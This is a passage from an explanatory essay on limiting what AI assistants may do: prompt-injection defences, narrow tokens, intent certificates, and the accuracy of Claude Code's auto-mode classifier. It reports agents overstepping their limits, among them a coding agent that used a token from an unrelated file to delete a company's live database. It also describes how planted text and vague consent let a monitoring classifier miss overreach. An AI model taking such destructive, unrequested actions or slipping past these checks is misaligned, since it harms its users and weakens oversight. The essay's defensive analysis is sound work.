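Branches in a plan can also leak information. Suppose the plan sends one of two prepared replies depending on something in the user's private notes. Neither reply contains text from the notes, so labels that track only copied data don't flag the leak, but anyone who sees which reply was sent learns something about the notes.

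### What the separation costs

The labels can also block a legitimate payment, because the plumber's real account number comes from an email too. The assistant then has to ask the user to confirm the number, which is a weak safeguard if she is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers were.

*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL and a similar system, Microsoft's FIDES, both did well on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents against prompt injection. FIDES plans one step at a time and hides untrusted results from the planner. Its designers reported only a modest loss in usefulness in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

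AgentDojo suits this approach because its agents use well-defined tools, such as one for sending email. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo tasks average about five tool calls and four branches. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so its plans have to cover every pop-up and login page that might appear. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches.

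With this design, the strongest models kept at most 57% of their usual performance on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. Some smaller models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because a careful plan helps a weak model more than it hinders it. The tested design had no rules about which data may go where, because a click has no fixed meaning that such a rule could refer to. The 57% therefore shows the effect of the fixed plan alone, and adding such rules could lower it further.

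Seip and colleagues recover much of the lost usefulness by letting the planner see part of the screen. Their system, SA-CUA, hides the whole screen by default and reveals only the parts that outsiders can't write to, such as an application's menus. It completed 86.2% of one set of tasks with planted text, compared with 18.5% for the computer-use version of CaMeL running the same model. None of the attacks on SA-CUA succeeded.

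SA-CUA can also accept a value from untrusted text without asking the user. In one example, the user wants a Python package (ready-made code) that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. Before SA-CUA accepts the name, a component that hasn't seen the post works out the expected name from trusted sources, and ordinary software checks whether the names match. Someone who tampers with the post can make the check fail but can't get a name of their choosing accepted.

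This works only if a trusted source has the answer. If the user has paid the plumber before, the assistant can compare the account number with her saved payees. If he is new, the assistant may have nothing to check the number against and will still have to ask her. The user also has to list the websites and contacts she trusts. The protection depends on none of them having been hacked, so it would be less reliable against a thief who had taken over the plumber's email account and sent the invoice from there.

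An assistant with a memory also needs protection across requests, because it might save planted text during one task and act on it weeks later in another. *SPA* (2026) addresses this by keeping the labels on saved material and not showing its contents to the planner again. As with the other designs, stricter enforcement makes the assistant less useful.

### What the separation can't handle

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that a sufficiently flexible plan wouldn't reduce usefulness in most cases, because an assistant shouldn't take new instructions from untrusted text anyway. But people do ask assistants to do this. A user may tell her assistant to follow the instructions in her manager's email, just as a principal can tell a human agent to follow someone else's instructions.

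CaMeL's planner can't write a complete plan for this request because the steps are in an email it isn't allowed to read. Foerster and colleagues call such tasks a fundamental limitation of separating the two models. CaMeL is therefore sometimes stricter than the intent rule. That rule would let the assistant carry out the manager's ordinary requests, but not a request to send him the user's bank statements.

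Drafting a reply is also risky. The quarantined model has to read a stranger's email to answer it, so text planted in the email can still affect the draft. The draft might reveal private information or carry another planted instruction to a colleague's assistant. If the plan sends the reply automatically, the attacker doesn't need to add a step to get it sent. An assistant should show the user these drafts before sending them, or at least keep private information away from the model that writes them.

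Companies have good reason to make exceptions for awkward cases like these. *The LLMbda Calculus* warns that these systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and recommends that reviewers examine the exceptions closely. A company buying an assistant should ask which untrusted values the assistant may use without a check, since an attacker will look for them too.

### An assistant that misreads its own user

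None of this helps much when the assistant misunderstands its user. When OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's mail, no stranger was involved, and it acted on the inbox she had named, using rights she had given it. Even if a single capability had combined the inbox's name with the right to use it, as Hardy wanted, OpenClaw could still have deleted her mail. A read-only capability would have prevented the deletions, but someone would have had to choose that limit beforehand.

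Miller and colleagues acknowledge that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs. The compiler had two clear purposes, so its programmers could have assigned a key to each. But a request to tidy a shared folder is vaguer, and the right to change a file doesn't show which changes the user wanted.

CaMeL has the same weakness, because its plan depends on the privileged model interpreting the request correctly. If a user says "clean up my inbox" and the model takes this to mean deleting everything older than a month, the deletions go into the plan and the software carries them out. The labels won't necessarily block them, since the plan is based entirely on the user's own words.

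A complete plan lets the user check what the assistant will do before it starts. But the plans Foerster and colleagues tested for operating a computer averaged 213 lines of code, so most users would need a summary, which might not mention deletions.

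## Giving the assistant less access than the user has

Narrower access limits the damage when an assistant misreads its user, but people often don't know how much access it has. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles, learned how much access a coding agent had when it deleted the company's live database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

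In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. This required a token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single command, which deleted the volume and, with it, the live database and the backups. Crane says this took nine seconds.

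The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway later recovered the data. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the command had only made the backups look unavailable.

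PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services, but the token gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. Crane blames Railway, saying it offered no way to limit a token's access. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying customers could get a token for a single project, or for one environment within it, such as staging. But he concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make this choice obvious.

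Both may be partly right. A token for the staging environment presumably couldn't have deleted the live database. But PocketOS probably needed to manage the addresses of its live services. Apart from a separate system for outside apps, Abdelwahab lists no token that can change domains but can't delete storage.

Like OpenClaw's deletions, this deletion was within the user's permissions and the agent's access, but nobody had asked for it or given the agent the token. An assistant that can read a user's files can use any password or token stored in them, so it may be able to do more than the list of connected accounts suggests.

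Railway has since made deletions sent by software reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its website (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). This narrows access usefully because the assistant can still delete things but can't immediately destroy them. It works only if someone notices a mistaken deletion within that time.

### When the assistant can open whatever the user can

Companies also give assistants broad access on purpose. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, chats and documents. According to Microsoft's documentation, it draws only on content that the employee has permission to view. So if an employee can't open her colleagues' salary files, Copilot won't use them to answer her questions.

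However, many companies have shared files too widely, which Microsoft calls oversharing. Suppose a manager once gave the whole company access to a salary spreadsheet because that was the quickest way to share it with three people. The spreadsheet stayed private for years only because nobody else knew it existed. When an employee asks Copilot what her team earns, it may find the spreadsheet and answer, because she has permission to open it.

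Microsoft advises companies to correct such permissions before they introduce Copilot widely. Administrators can use its tools to find sites that are open to large numbers of people, then ask the owners to review who needs access. As a temporary measure while owners complete these reviews, Microsoft has offered a setting that restricts company-wide search and Copilot to up to 100 approved sites. The setting doesn't change anyone's permissions, and employees can still get results from files they own or have recently opened.

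Correcting permissions keeps employees out of files they should never have been able to open, but it doesn't limit the assistant to the files each request needs. A personnel manager can legitimately open every salary file, so an assistant that inherits her access can read them all even when she only wants help with a newsletter.

### Separate accounts and narrower tokens

The alternative to inheritance is least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its current task needs. One way to start is to give the assistant its own account. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that agents shouldn't impersonate users and should act only under a delegation from one. If the assistant has a separate account, the company's records can show whether the user or her assistant opened a file, and she can cut off the assistant's access without changing her own password.

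A separate account can be dangerous if it has more rights than the person using it, as with the service account that could open every personnel file. Ibrahim and Li avoid this by deriving the agent's access from the user's. In their example, Bob delegates for one hour to an agent working in the engineering department's part of the system. The agent can open a folder there only if Bob may view it and his delegation is still valid. After an hour, the agent loses access even if Bob has forgotten about the delegation.

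Many web services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize an app to act for her without giving it her password. The service gives the app a token with scopes, which are permissions such as reading email or making transfers. Usually anyone who holds the token can use it, so leaving one in a file is risky.

A service can issue much narrower tokens if its software supports them. For example, suppose a user wants her assistant to pay the plumber's invoice of up to €200:

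| Limit | Broad token | Narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | All her accounts | Her current account |
| Action | Anything she can do at the bank | One payment to the plumber |
| Amount | Her whole balance | €200 |
| Time | Until she cancels it | One hour |

Someone who stole the narrow token could at worst pay the plumber €200 within the hour.

Another precaution is to keep the token away from the assistant. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reviews systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials and carries out only operations that match an approval. Cursor couldn't have used the Railway token if PocketOS had kept it with such an intermediary instead of in a file.

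Some limits the user sets may not carry over to other systems. Zhou and Zhang imagine a user who allows her assistant to send a particular summary to Alice. If the mail service's tokens can express only a general permission to send mail, the service will also accept a message to Bob, even though it checks the token correctly. So whoever sets up the assistant needs to find out which limits the service enforces, and have other software enforce the rest before a request reaches the service.

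### Passing access to other AI agents

An assistant may give parts of a job to other AI agents, but it should give them only part of its access. Surapani and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the user and the company operating the assistant, through the assistant and these agents, to the services they use. In a well-designed system, authority can only shrink as it passes down the chain. An assistant with €1,500 to arrange a holiday might give one agent a token to buy a single flight for up to €400.

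Macaroons, a token design from 2014, carry conditions such as a maximum amount, and a service honours the token only if all of them are met. A holder can add conditions before passing the token on, but can't remove any. So the flight helper could give another agent a limit of €300, but not €500.

Limiting each agent doesn't necessarily limit the whole task. In another example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorizes the purchase of one item, and her assistant asks two agents to buy it, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but she ends up with two. To prevent this, the software should keep a shared count and make each agent reserve the item before buying it. Checking the count and reserving the item must happen in one step, or both agents could see that one item is left to buy and each buy one.

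If a shop's reply is lost, the purchase may still have gone through, and trying again could buy a second item. A shop can recognise a repeated order if it carries the same identifier, but an AI agent may change its plan after the failure and send a new order to a different shop. Cancelling the agent's access token would prevent another attempt but wouldn't cancel the original order. The software should treat the item as possibly bought until it can confirm whether the order went through. Surapani and colleagues count limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

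### Working out a payment from the request

Somebody still has to choose the limits for each request, and sometimes nobody knows the right ones in advance. If a user asks her assistant to pay a quarter of her credit card balance, the amount depends on a balance the assistant hasn't looked up yet. A $500 cap would cover most months, but it would also let the assistant pay $499 when she owed $300.

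Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose a system called PAuth that derives the permitted payment from the request itself. It doesn't rely on the assistant being honest or competent, because the services do the checking. In their main example, the user writes that if the balance on her Citi credit card is over $1,000, the assistant should pay a quarter of it from her Chase bank account. PAuth then works as follows:

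1. The user signs the request electronically so that the assistant can't alter it, and the signed text goes to both Citi and Chase.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the request into a short program. Ordinary software picks out the parts that determine the calls this bank should expect, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice. Chase's slice allows a transfer to her Citi card of the balance divided by four, if the balance is over $1,000.
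3. The assistant asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an "envelope", a signed record of the value and where it came from.
4. The assistant asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that $1,200 is over $1,000 and that a quarter of it is $300, and makes the payment.

If the assistant tries to pay $301, or to send the $300 to somebody called John, Chase asks the user whether she wants this. Chase also asks if the balance is $900 and the assistant tries to pay $225, because the condition in her request isn't met. Once the task is over, the assistant has no general permission to make transfers.

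Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, nearly all of them adapted from AgentDojo. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for instance by changing the recipient or skipping a condition, and PAuth referred all of them to the user. All 100 tasks ran without a question to the user when the requests stated every detail, compared with 71 when the requests kept their original wording. One of the original requests was to update the rent payment for next month. The bank can't turn this into a precise rule because the user hasn't given the new rent.

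PAuth also saves the user many approvals, because she approves the request once instead of approving each call. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five. Approving each call would also have meant checking amounts that the assistant had calculated during the task. The translation cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task on average, but every service involved has to pay for its own translation.

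The perfect scores are good evidence that the checking software works, but they don't mean that PAuth prevents all overreach. PAuth refers an unexpected call to the user, who may approve it, as participants in Yan's experiment often did. PAuth's users might do better than those participants because it should ask less often and names the exact amount and recipient.

With PAuth, each service also needs a language model and sees the text of the whole request, including parts that don't concern it. A company can instead run an intermediary that does the checking and holds ordinary OAuth tokens, but then security depends on that intermediary.

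### When the translation is wrong

Sharma and colleagues assume the request is unambiguous and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. They argue that if a bank's model makes a mistake, the user will almost always just get an unnecessary question. A wrong payment would go through only if the bank's wrong rule matched the assistant's wrong payment, which is very unlikely given how many amounts and recipients are possible.

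This holds if the two mistakes are unrelated. But the assistant and the bank may well use similar models, which could misread a vague request in the same way. The wrong action would then match the bank's rule and go ahead without a question.

The translation can also fix a choice that only the user can make. In one test task, the user asks the assistant to refund the $10 she just received from a friend. The bank's rule searches her recent transactions for an incoming payment of exactly $10 and allows a refund only to its sender, which stops the assistant from sending the money to a stranger. But if two people had each paid her $10, the rule would pick the sender of the first matching payment, who might not be the friend she meant.

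To reduce such mistakes, Sharma and colleagues suggest that the assistant restate the request and have the user confirm it, like a travel agent reading back an itinerary. The restatement should include whatever the software filled in, such as the friend's name.

### Intent certificates

A company can also base the assistant's access on each request without needing every bank and shop to cooperate. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway between the assistant and the company's systems. For each request, the gateway issues an intent certificate, a short-lived record of what the request allows.

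Suppose an employee writes, "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve". The gateway bases the certificate only on her own message, so text in an attachment can't add to it. The certificate lists the permitted kinds of action, such as reading or deleting, and the records they apply to. It also sets the largest permitted effect and an expiry time. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, the certificate lasts five minutes.

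The gateway then hides the tools that the request doesn't need and, before running each proposed action, checks it against the certificate. The certificate can remove access that the company's rules allow but can't add any. The gateway therefore starts with everything the full-authority rule permits and tries to remove whatever the intent rule forbids.

A single certificate for handling the duplicate records would have to allow deletion before anyone knew which record to delete. The gateway therefore issues one certificate for finding and showing the duplicates. After the employee picks a record, it issues another for deleting only that record.

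Zhu and Wang had three openly available models write the certificates and plan the actions in 306 runs. In 198 of these, the request was ambiguous or something pushed the assistant to go beyond it. The gateway completed no unsafe actions, but it accepted 40 unsafe actions as drafts for someone to review.

The other 108 runs were ordinary requests, and the assistant didn't complete any of them outright. It produced a draft for review in 36, and in 67 the model's call was malformed. An assistant that hardly completes anything can easily avoid unsafe actions. Zhu and Wang also didn't run these models without certificates for comparison. In a separate test with scripted actions, the gateway's older protections prevented every unsafe action on their own, so certificates may not explain the result.

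In the scripted test, which used accurate certificates written by the researchers, the gateway hid about three quarters of the tools and accepted no unsafe drafts. Models had trouble writing certificates that precise. Across 55 requests, they identified the right kind of action 73% to 85% of the time, but the exact records or other resources only 18% to 58% of the time.

Most of the unsafe drafts reflect this weakness. In 24 of the 40, the certificate left out a limit such as the amount, or stated it too loosely. If an employee asks for a new entry of 23.50 and the certificate allows a new entry of any size, it also allows an entry of 2,350. Zhu and Wang applied stricter checks to the recorded runs and found that these would have stopped all 40 unsafe drafts, but would also have cut the useful ones from 36 to 15. Newer models would probably write better certificates than these three did,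 but a company should still test amounts and the names of records separately from the kind of action.

### Narrow access that is still too broad

Even a correct and narrow token can permit the wrong action. In the folder-tidying scenario from Qu and colleagues, a token that covered only that folder, allowed deletion and expired after ten minutes would still have let the assistant delete the passwords. A token limited to the two junk files would have prevented this, but identifying those files was most of the task.

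The access a task needs also depends on how the assistant decides to do it. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to write a report from approved records. It could process them on the company's computers, or retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. If it chooses the outside service, every permission it requests may be necessary for that plan, even though the report could be written with less access.

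Software that only trims a finished plan's permissions won't find a different plan that needs less access. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the assistant to look first for a good enough plan that fits the access it already has, and to request more only if it can't find one. Sometimes neither of two plans is clearly less intrusive, for instance when one requires reading sensitive files and the other sending less sensitive ones to an outsider. The user or her employer should then choose between them.

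### Letting the assistant look around first

An assistant often can't tell what access it needs until it has examined the files or messages. Zhou and Zhang propose first authorizing only limited exploration. The assistant would then use what it learns to look for a plan within its current access, and ask separately for any further access.

For the shared folder, the assistant might start with permission to list and read the files but not to change or send them. It could then propose moving 31 files into subfolders and deleting two exact duplicates. If the user agrees, the assistant gets a token that allows those moves and deletions and expires that afternoon. It can't move or delete any other file, even one it later classifies as junk.

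The two certificates for finding and deleting a duplicate record work similarly. PAuth also allows this approach. If a user wants a message sent to the third address in her contacts file, the assistant can look up the address first, put it in the request and highlight it for her to confirm. The mail service can then check for that exact address.

Zhou and Zhang present staged authorization as a research direction and haven't tested it. It fits the evidence on approvals, since Claude Code's users reject far more plans than single actions. But read-only exploration still carries risks. The assistant may see private files unrelated to the task, and a planted instruction in one of them could influence the plan it proposes. During this stage, the assistant should be unable to send anything to outsiders and should search only the places the task is likely to involve. At PocketOS, it would have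 had access to the staging environment and the code for the task, but not to the unrelated file that held the token.

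## Checking actions against the request before they run

Even an assistant with narrow access can usually do things the user didn't ask for. Some companies therefore have a second AI model compare proposed actions with the user's request before they run. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, released in March 2026 as a research preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps.

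### The order of decisions

Auto mode sends only some actions to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. As Anthropic described it in March, the software goes through these steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching the code, run at once. So do actions that match a rule the user has written, such as always allowing one particular test. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let any code run.
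2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because users can inspect and reverse them through the project's version history.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including commands typed into the terminal, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier has a fast stage that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If this stage flags an action, the model reasons through the same material before deciding. Most actions pass the fast stage, so the slower one rarely runs. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user.

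The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or tool results. Anthropic left out the explanations because Claude might otherwise persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. Anthropic also tried a version without the user's messages, which missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

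### What counts as authorization

The classifier's instructions treat what the user asked for as authorized. Anything Claude chose for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, even if it would help with the user's goal.

When the user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", Claude chose to include the shared server, to identify old branches by their names and to delete them. She had specified none of this, and the deletion would be hard to reverse, so auto mode should block it. If she had asked Claude to delete two named branches from the server, she would have made all of these choices herself.

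In another of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. Claude looks through the list of jobs, picks the one with the most similar name and tries to cancel it. The user authorized cancelling a job, but Claude chose which one, and it might belong to somebody else. Auto mode should block this too.

Agency law might decide the second case differently. If the user has only one job running, any reasonable person would take "my job" to mean that one, and looking up its number is an incidental step. The classifier can't tell whose job it is, because it sees the command to cancel a job but not the list of jobs and their owners. Anthropic accepts this limitation because such lists and files can contain planted instructions. The user can avoid the problem by writing "cancel job 4812" herself.

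Authorization can also be lost, or wrongly assumed, when Claude passes part of the work to another AI agent. Claude's instruction then takes the place of the user's message, so everything the other agent does to follow it looks authorized. The classifier therefore checks the instruction at the handover, when it can still compare that instruction with what the user wrote.

By November, Anthropic's *Permission modes* explained in more detail how specific the user has to be. Its main example is a force push, which replaces a branch's history on the shared server and can destroy colleagues' work. The table combines these rules with those in Anthropic's guide to configuring auto mode.

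| What the user wrote | What Claude tries to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up the repo" | Force-push a branch | Blocked, because the request is too general |
| "You can force-push" | Force-push a branch | Blocked, because she didn't say which branch |
| "Force-push this branch" | Force-push that branch | Allowed |
| "Force-push this branch" | Force-push it again later | Blocked, unless she gave standing approval |
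| "Don't push" | Send ordinary changes to the server | Blocked, though auto mode normally allows it |

A prohibition like the one in the last row stays in force until the user lifts it. If she tells Claude to wait until she has reviewed something, Claude can't lift the restriction by concluding that she has. But the classifier finds the prohibition by rereading the conversation each time, so the prohibition can be lost if compaction removes the message that states it. Summer Yue believes this happened to hers. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the software stores outside the conversation.

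### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, or about 40. In a second test, it missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases of overreach, taken from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

Nine misses out of 52 leave the true miss rate very uncertain. If it were 30%, 52 cases would produce 15.6 misses on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3. Nine is two standard deviations below that average, so 30% is about the highest rate that fits the result. The same calculation gives a lowest rate of about 9%, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for wrongly blocked actions is much narrower, from about 0.3% to 0.5%.

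These intervals account for chance but not for how Anthropic chose the cases. The collection includes only overreach that someone noticed, and unnoticed overreach may be harder to catch. Anthropic also used the 52 cases to tune the fast stage, and a classifier tends to do better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones.

When overreach is rare, most blocks can be wrong even if the classifier wrongly blocks few acceptable actions. If one action in 1,000 is overreach, then out of 100,000 actions the classifier would catch 83 of the 100 overreaching ones and wrongly block about 400 acceptable ones. This is tolerable because a wrong block normally means only that Claude tries another way, but users who usually find nothing wrong with blocked actions could start approving them without checking.

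### Mistaken evidence of consent

The fast stage alone missed 6.6% of the overreach but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the reasoning stage cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. So in more than half of those misses, the fast stage had flagged the action and the reasoning stage let it through.

Anthropic's explanation fits this pattern. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger, such as a deletion or a force push, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier took this as permission for a force push. In others, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic says the classifier finds "approval-shaped evidence" but doesn't check whether it covers everything the action would do.

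A user's words count as consent only if they cover the kind of action, its target and its scope. "Clean up the PR" names a target but doesn't specify what to do to it. Approval to delete one branch doesn't extend to the next branch. Similarly, under agency law, a principal who ratifies a single act does not by that alone authorize later ones.

Anthropic wrote in March that it had tried rewording the classifier's instructions but had found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The stricter rules in the November documentation, such as the requirement to name the branch, are aimed at this error. It is unclear how much they help, because Anthropic's August figures don't include a repeat of the test on real overreach.

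### Independent tests

In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran AmPermBench, the hardest published test of how auto mode judges what a user has authorized. For the test, described in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, they wrote 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many targets they seemed to cover and how much damage a mistake could do. In a typical one, the user asks Claude to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", but the list of jobs includes others with similar names that she didn't mean.

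Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of the 142 that went beyond the request, auto mode allowed 115, or 81.0%. In 51 of those cases the action was an edit inside the project, which auto mode doesn't review. The classifier's own record was still poor:

| | All actions | Actions the classifier reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions allowed | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) |
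| Authorized actions blocked | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

Ji and colleagues stress that these rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their tests deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested only one model, with simulated tools, on a version of auto mode that Anthropic has since changed. Their answer key is strict as well. Some requests mention "the stale jobs" without saying whose, and the key permits only the user's own, although the user might have meant everyone's.

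The classifier seems to have reacted more to how dangerous an action looked than to whether the user had asked for it. When the request concerned a live system or a shared server, the share of authorized actions it wrongly blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while the share of unauthorized actions it allowed fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

AI reviewers can judge authorization much more easily when it is written down. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave AI reviewers the same operation with different evidence about who had permitted it. For instance, a refund is allowed while an employee's delegation is active and forbidden once it is revoked. Two of the eight reviewers judged all 160 cases correctly. One of the others approved 72 of the 80 forbidden operations because it checked for harmful content instead of permission. Strong models can evidently apply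 a clear grant of authority, so much of the difficulty in AmPermBench probably comes from working out what a loose request grants.

Jing and colleagues also tested whether a second reviewer helps. On 1,215 requests under formal access rules, the best reviewer wrongly approved one and wrongly refused ten. Requiring another reviewer to agree to each approval eliminated the wrong approval, but also 171 correct ones. Auto mode's reasoning stage has the opposite effect. It reviews only the actions the fast stage would block, so it can restore permitted actions but can't catch anything the fast stage missed.

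A user can also authorize a command without authorizing what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to remove the files left over from the last build and compile the program again. The usual command reads its instructions from a file in the project, so it can delete only the leftover files in one project and the source code in another. A reviewer that sees only the request and the command can't tell which it will delete.

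Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment first and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer objects, the software restores the earlier state. Of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems, including auto mode with another company's model as its classifier. This works for files, which the software can restore, but it would be less useful for an assistant that sends email, because nobody can undo a message once it has arrived.

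### Anthropic's later figures

In the experiment with paid testers that Anthropic reported in August, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands. Those commands were clearly dangerous, so the result shows little about how auto mode handles requests that are merely vague.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety software had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This is the closest Anthropic has come to measuring unauthorized harm in real use. However, users chose their own mode, and people who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so if the software flags harmless auto mode sessions more readily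 than harmless manual ones, auto mode will look safer than it is.

About 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful, but mistaken blocks alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, a session of 26 such actions has about a 10% chance of containing at least one wrong block (1 − 0.996²⁶).

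### The user's intention or the developer's default

According to Anthropic, some of auto mode's blocks are absolute, such as the one on sending private data to outsiders, and the user can't lift them without leaving auto mode. Other blocks can be lifted by listed exceptions or by a message in which the user describes the exact action. The tests in *Ajar* (2026) suggest that the user's words affect what auto mode allows, since it allowed every call tested when the instruction for that call was in the user's own message.

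For the most part, though, Anthropic's list of dangerous actions determines whether the user's intention matters. Suppose a user asks why her code is slow, and Claude rewrites three files in the project. The classifier's instructions say that a question is not an order, but the classifier never reviews those edits. The intent rule would forbid the edits, but it would permit some actions that auto mode blocks, such as cancelling the user's only job when she says "cancel my job".

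Auto mode's defaults can change while the user's intentions stay the same. In March, Anthropic's list of actions that auto mode blocks included pushing changes straight to a project's main branch. By November, auto mode allowed these pushes by default, and users who wanted to approve them had to add a rule.

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar division in the coding agent Codex. A separate reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorized them, so a low-risk action doesn't need any sign that the user wanted it.

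Some defaults are necessary because users leave so much unsaid. In agency law, the customs of the trade fill the same gap, and most programmers would surely want to be asked before an assistant destroyed unsaved work. But customs develop from the practice of many principals and agents, whereas one company wrote this list, and it can't know every user's habits. A company's checks should therefore count as a safeguard against serious overreach, not as proof that an action was within what the user meant to authorize.

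Users and employers can tell the classifier in plain language which services they trust and which actions need an explicit request. An employee's own exception can override an ordinary block that the employer added, so limits that no employee may lift belong in the employer's deny rules, which the software applies before the classifier evaluates the action.

Adjusting the defaults matters more as auto mode spreads beyond programming. Its published error rates come from Claude Code, and most of the dangers it lists concern code, servers and credentials. Someone using such a check for email or shopping would need to add actions such as accepting an invitation or buying a non-refundable ticket to the list, and test whether the classifier can tell when the user has asked for them.

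## Dealing with banks, sellers and websites that meet the assistant

Suppose no check stops the assistant, and it buys the Dublin traveller a €430 ticket even though she set a limit of €400. She never authorized that price, but the airline didn't know about her limit and expects to keep the money.

Agency law settles such disputes between a principal and an outsider through apparent authority. Under section 2.03 of the third *Restatement*, the outsider's belief in the agent's authority must be reasonable and traceable to something the principal said or did.

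### Why an unauthorized purchase can bind the principal

In Kleinberger's example, Sam orders batteries against Rachael's instructions, and the order meets both conditions. The supplier believed Sam had the authority to order them because Rachael had put him in charge of the service station, so Rachael has to pay.

She wouldn't have to pay if Sam had ordered a sailing boat in the station's name, since no seller could reasonably think that a manager's job included buying one. She also wouldn't have to pay a supplier who had received a copy of her instruction to Sam. And if a stranger had introduced himself as her manager, his word alone wouldn't bind her, because she had done nothing to support it.

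Sam has a duty to follow Rachael's instructions, but the supplier's claim depends on what the supplier could see. The law makes Rachael bear the loss first because she chose Sam and could have warned the supplier, who had no way to discover a private instruction. She can then recover the loss from Sam, who still has no permission to order more batteries.

The second *Restatement* protected outsiders further by recognising an "inherent agency power" that could bind a principal even when the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority. DeMott argues in *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine* that this went too far, because a principal might have to honour a deal with an outsider who had notice that the agent lacked authority. The third *Restatement*, for which DeMott was the Reporter, dropped the idea. So a principal who makes the limits on her agent's authority known to outsiders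 can generally hold them to those limits.

### When software makes the deal

An assistant isn't a legal agent, so apparent authority applies to it only by analogy. The third *Restatement*'s commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions, even in a way nobody expected, that person bears the same consequences as they would for any other faulty instrument.

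The airline usually gets its €430 whether a court compares the assistant to Sam or to a faulty machine. But the comparison with a machine could be harsher on the user, because it treats whatever the assistant sends as her own act. Her protection would then have to come from contract law, where the test is what the airline could reasonably believe she had agreed to. One ticket at €430 looks like an ordinary order, but if the airline accepted an order for 43 tickets in the same passenger's name without asking about it, its claim would be weaker.

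Companies have already tried to deny responsibility for what their software tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but a page linked from the answer said that the airline gave no such reductions after the trip. Moffatt flew at full price, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

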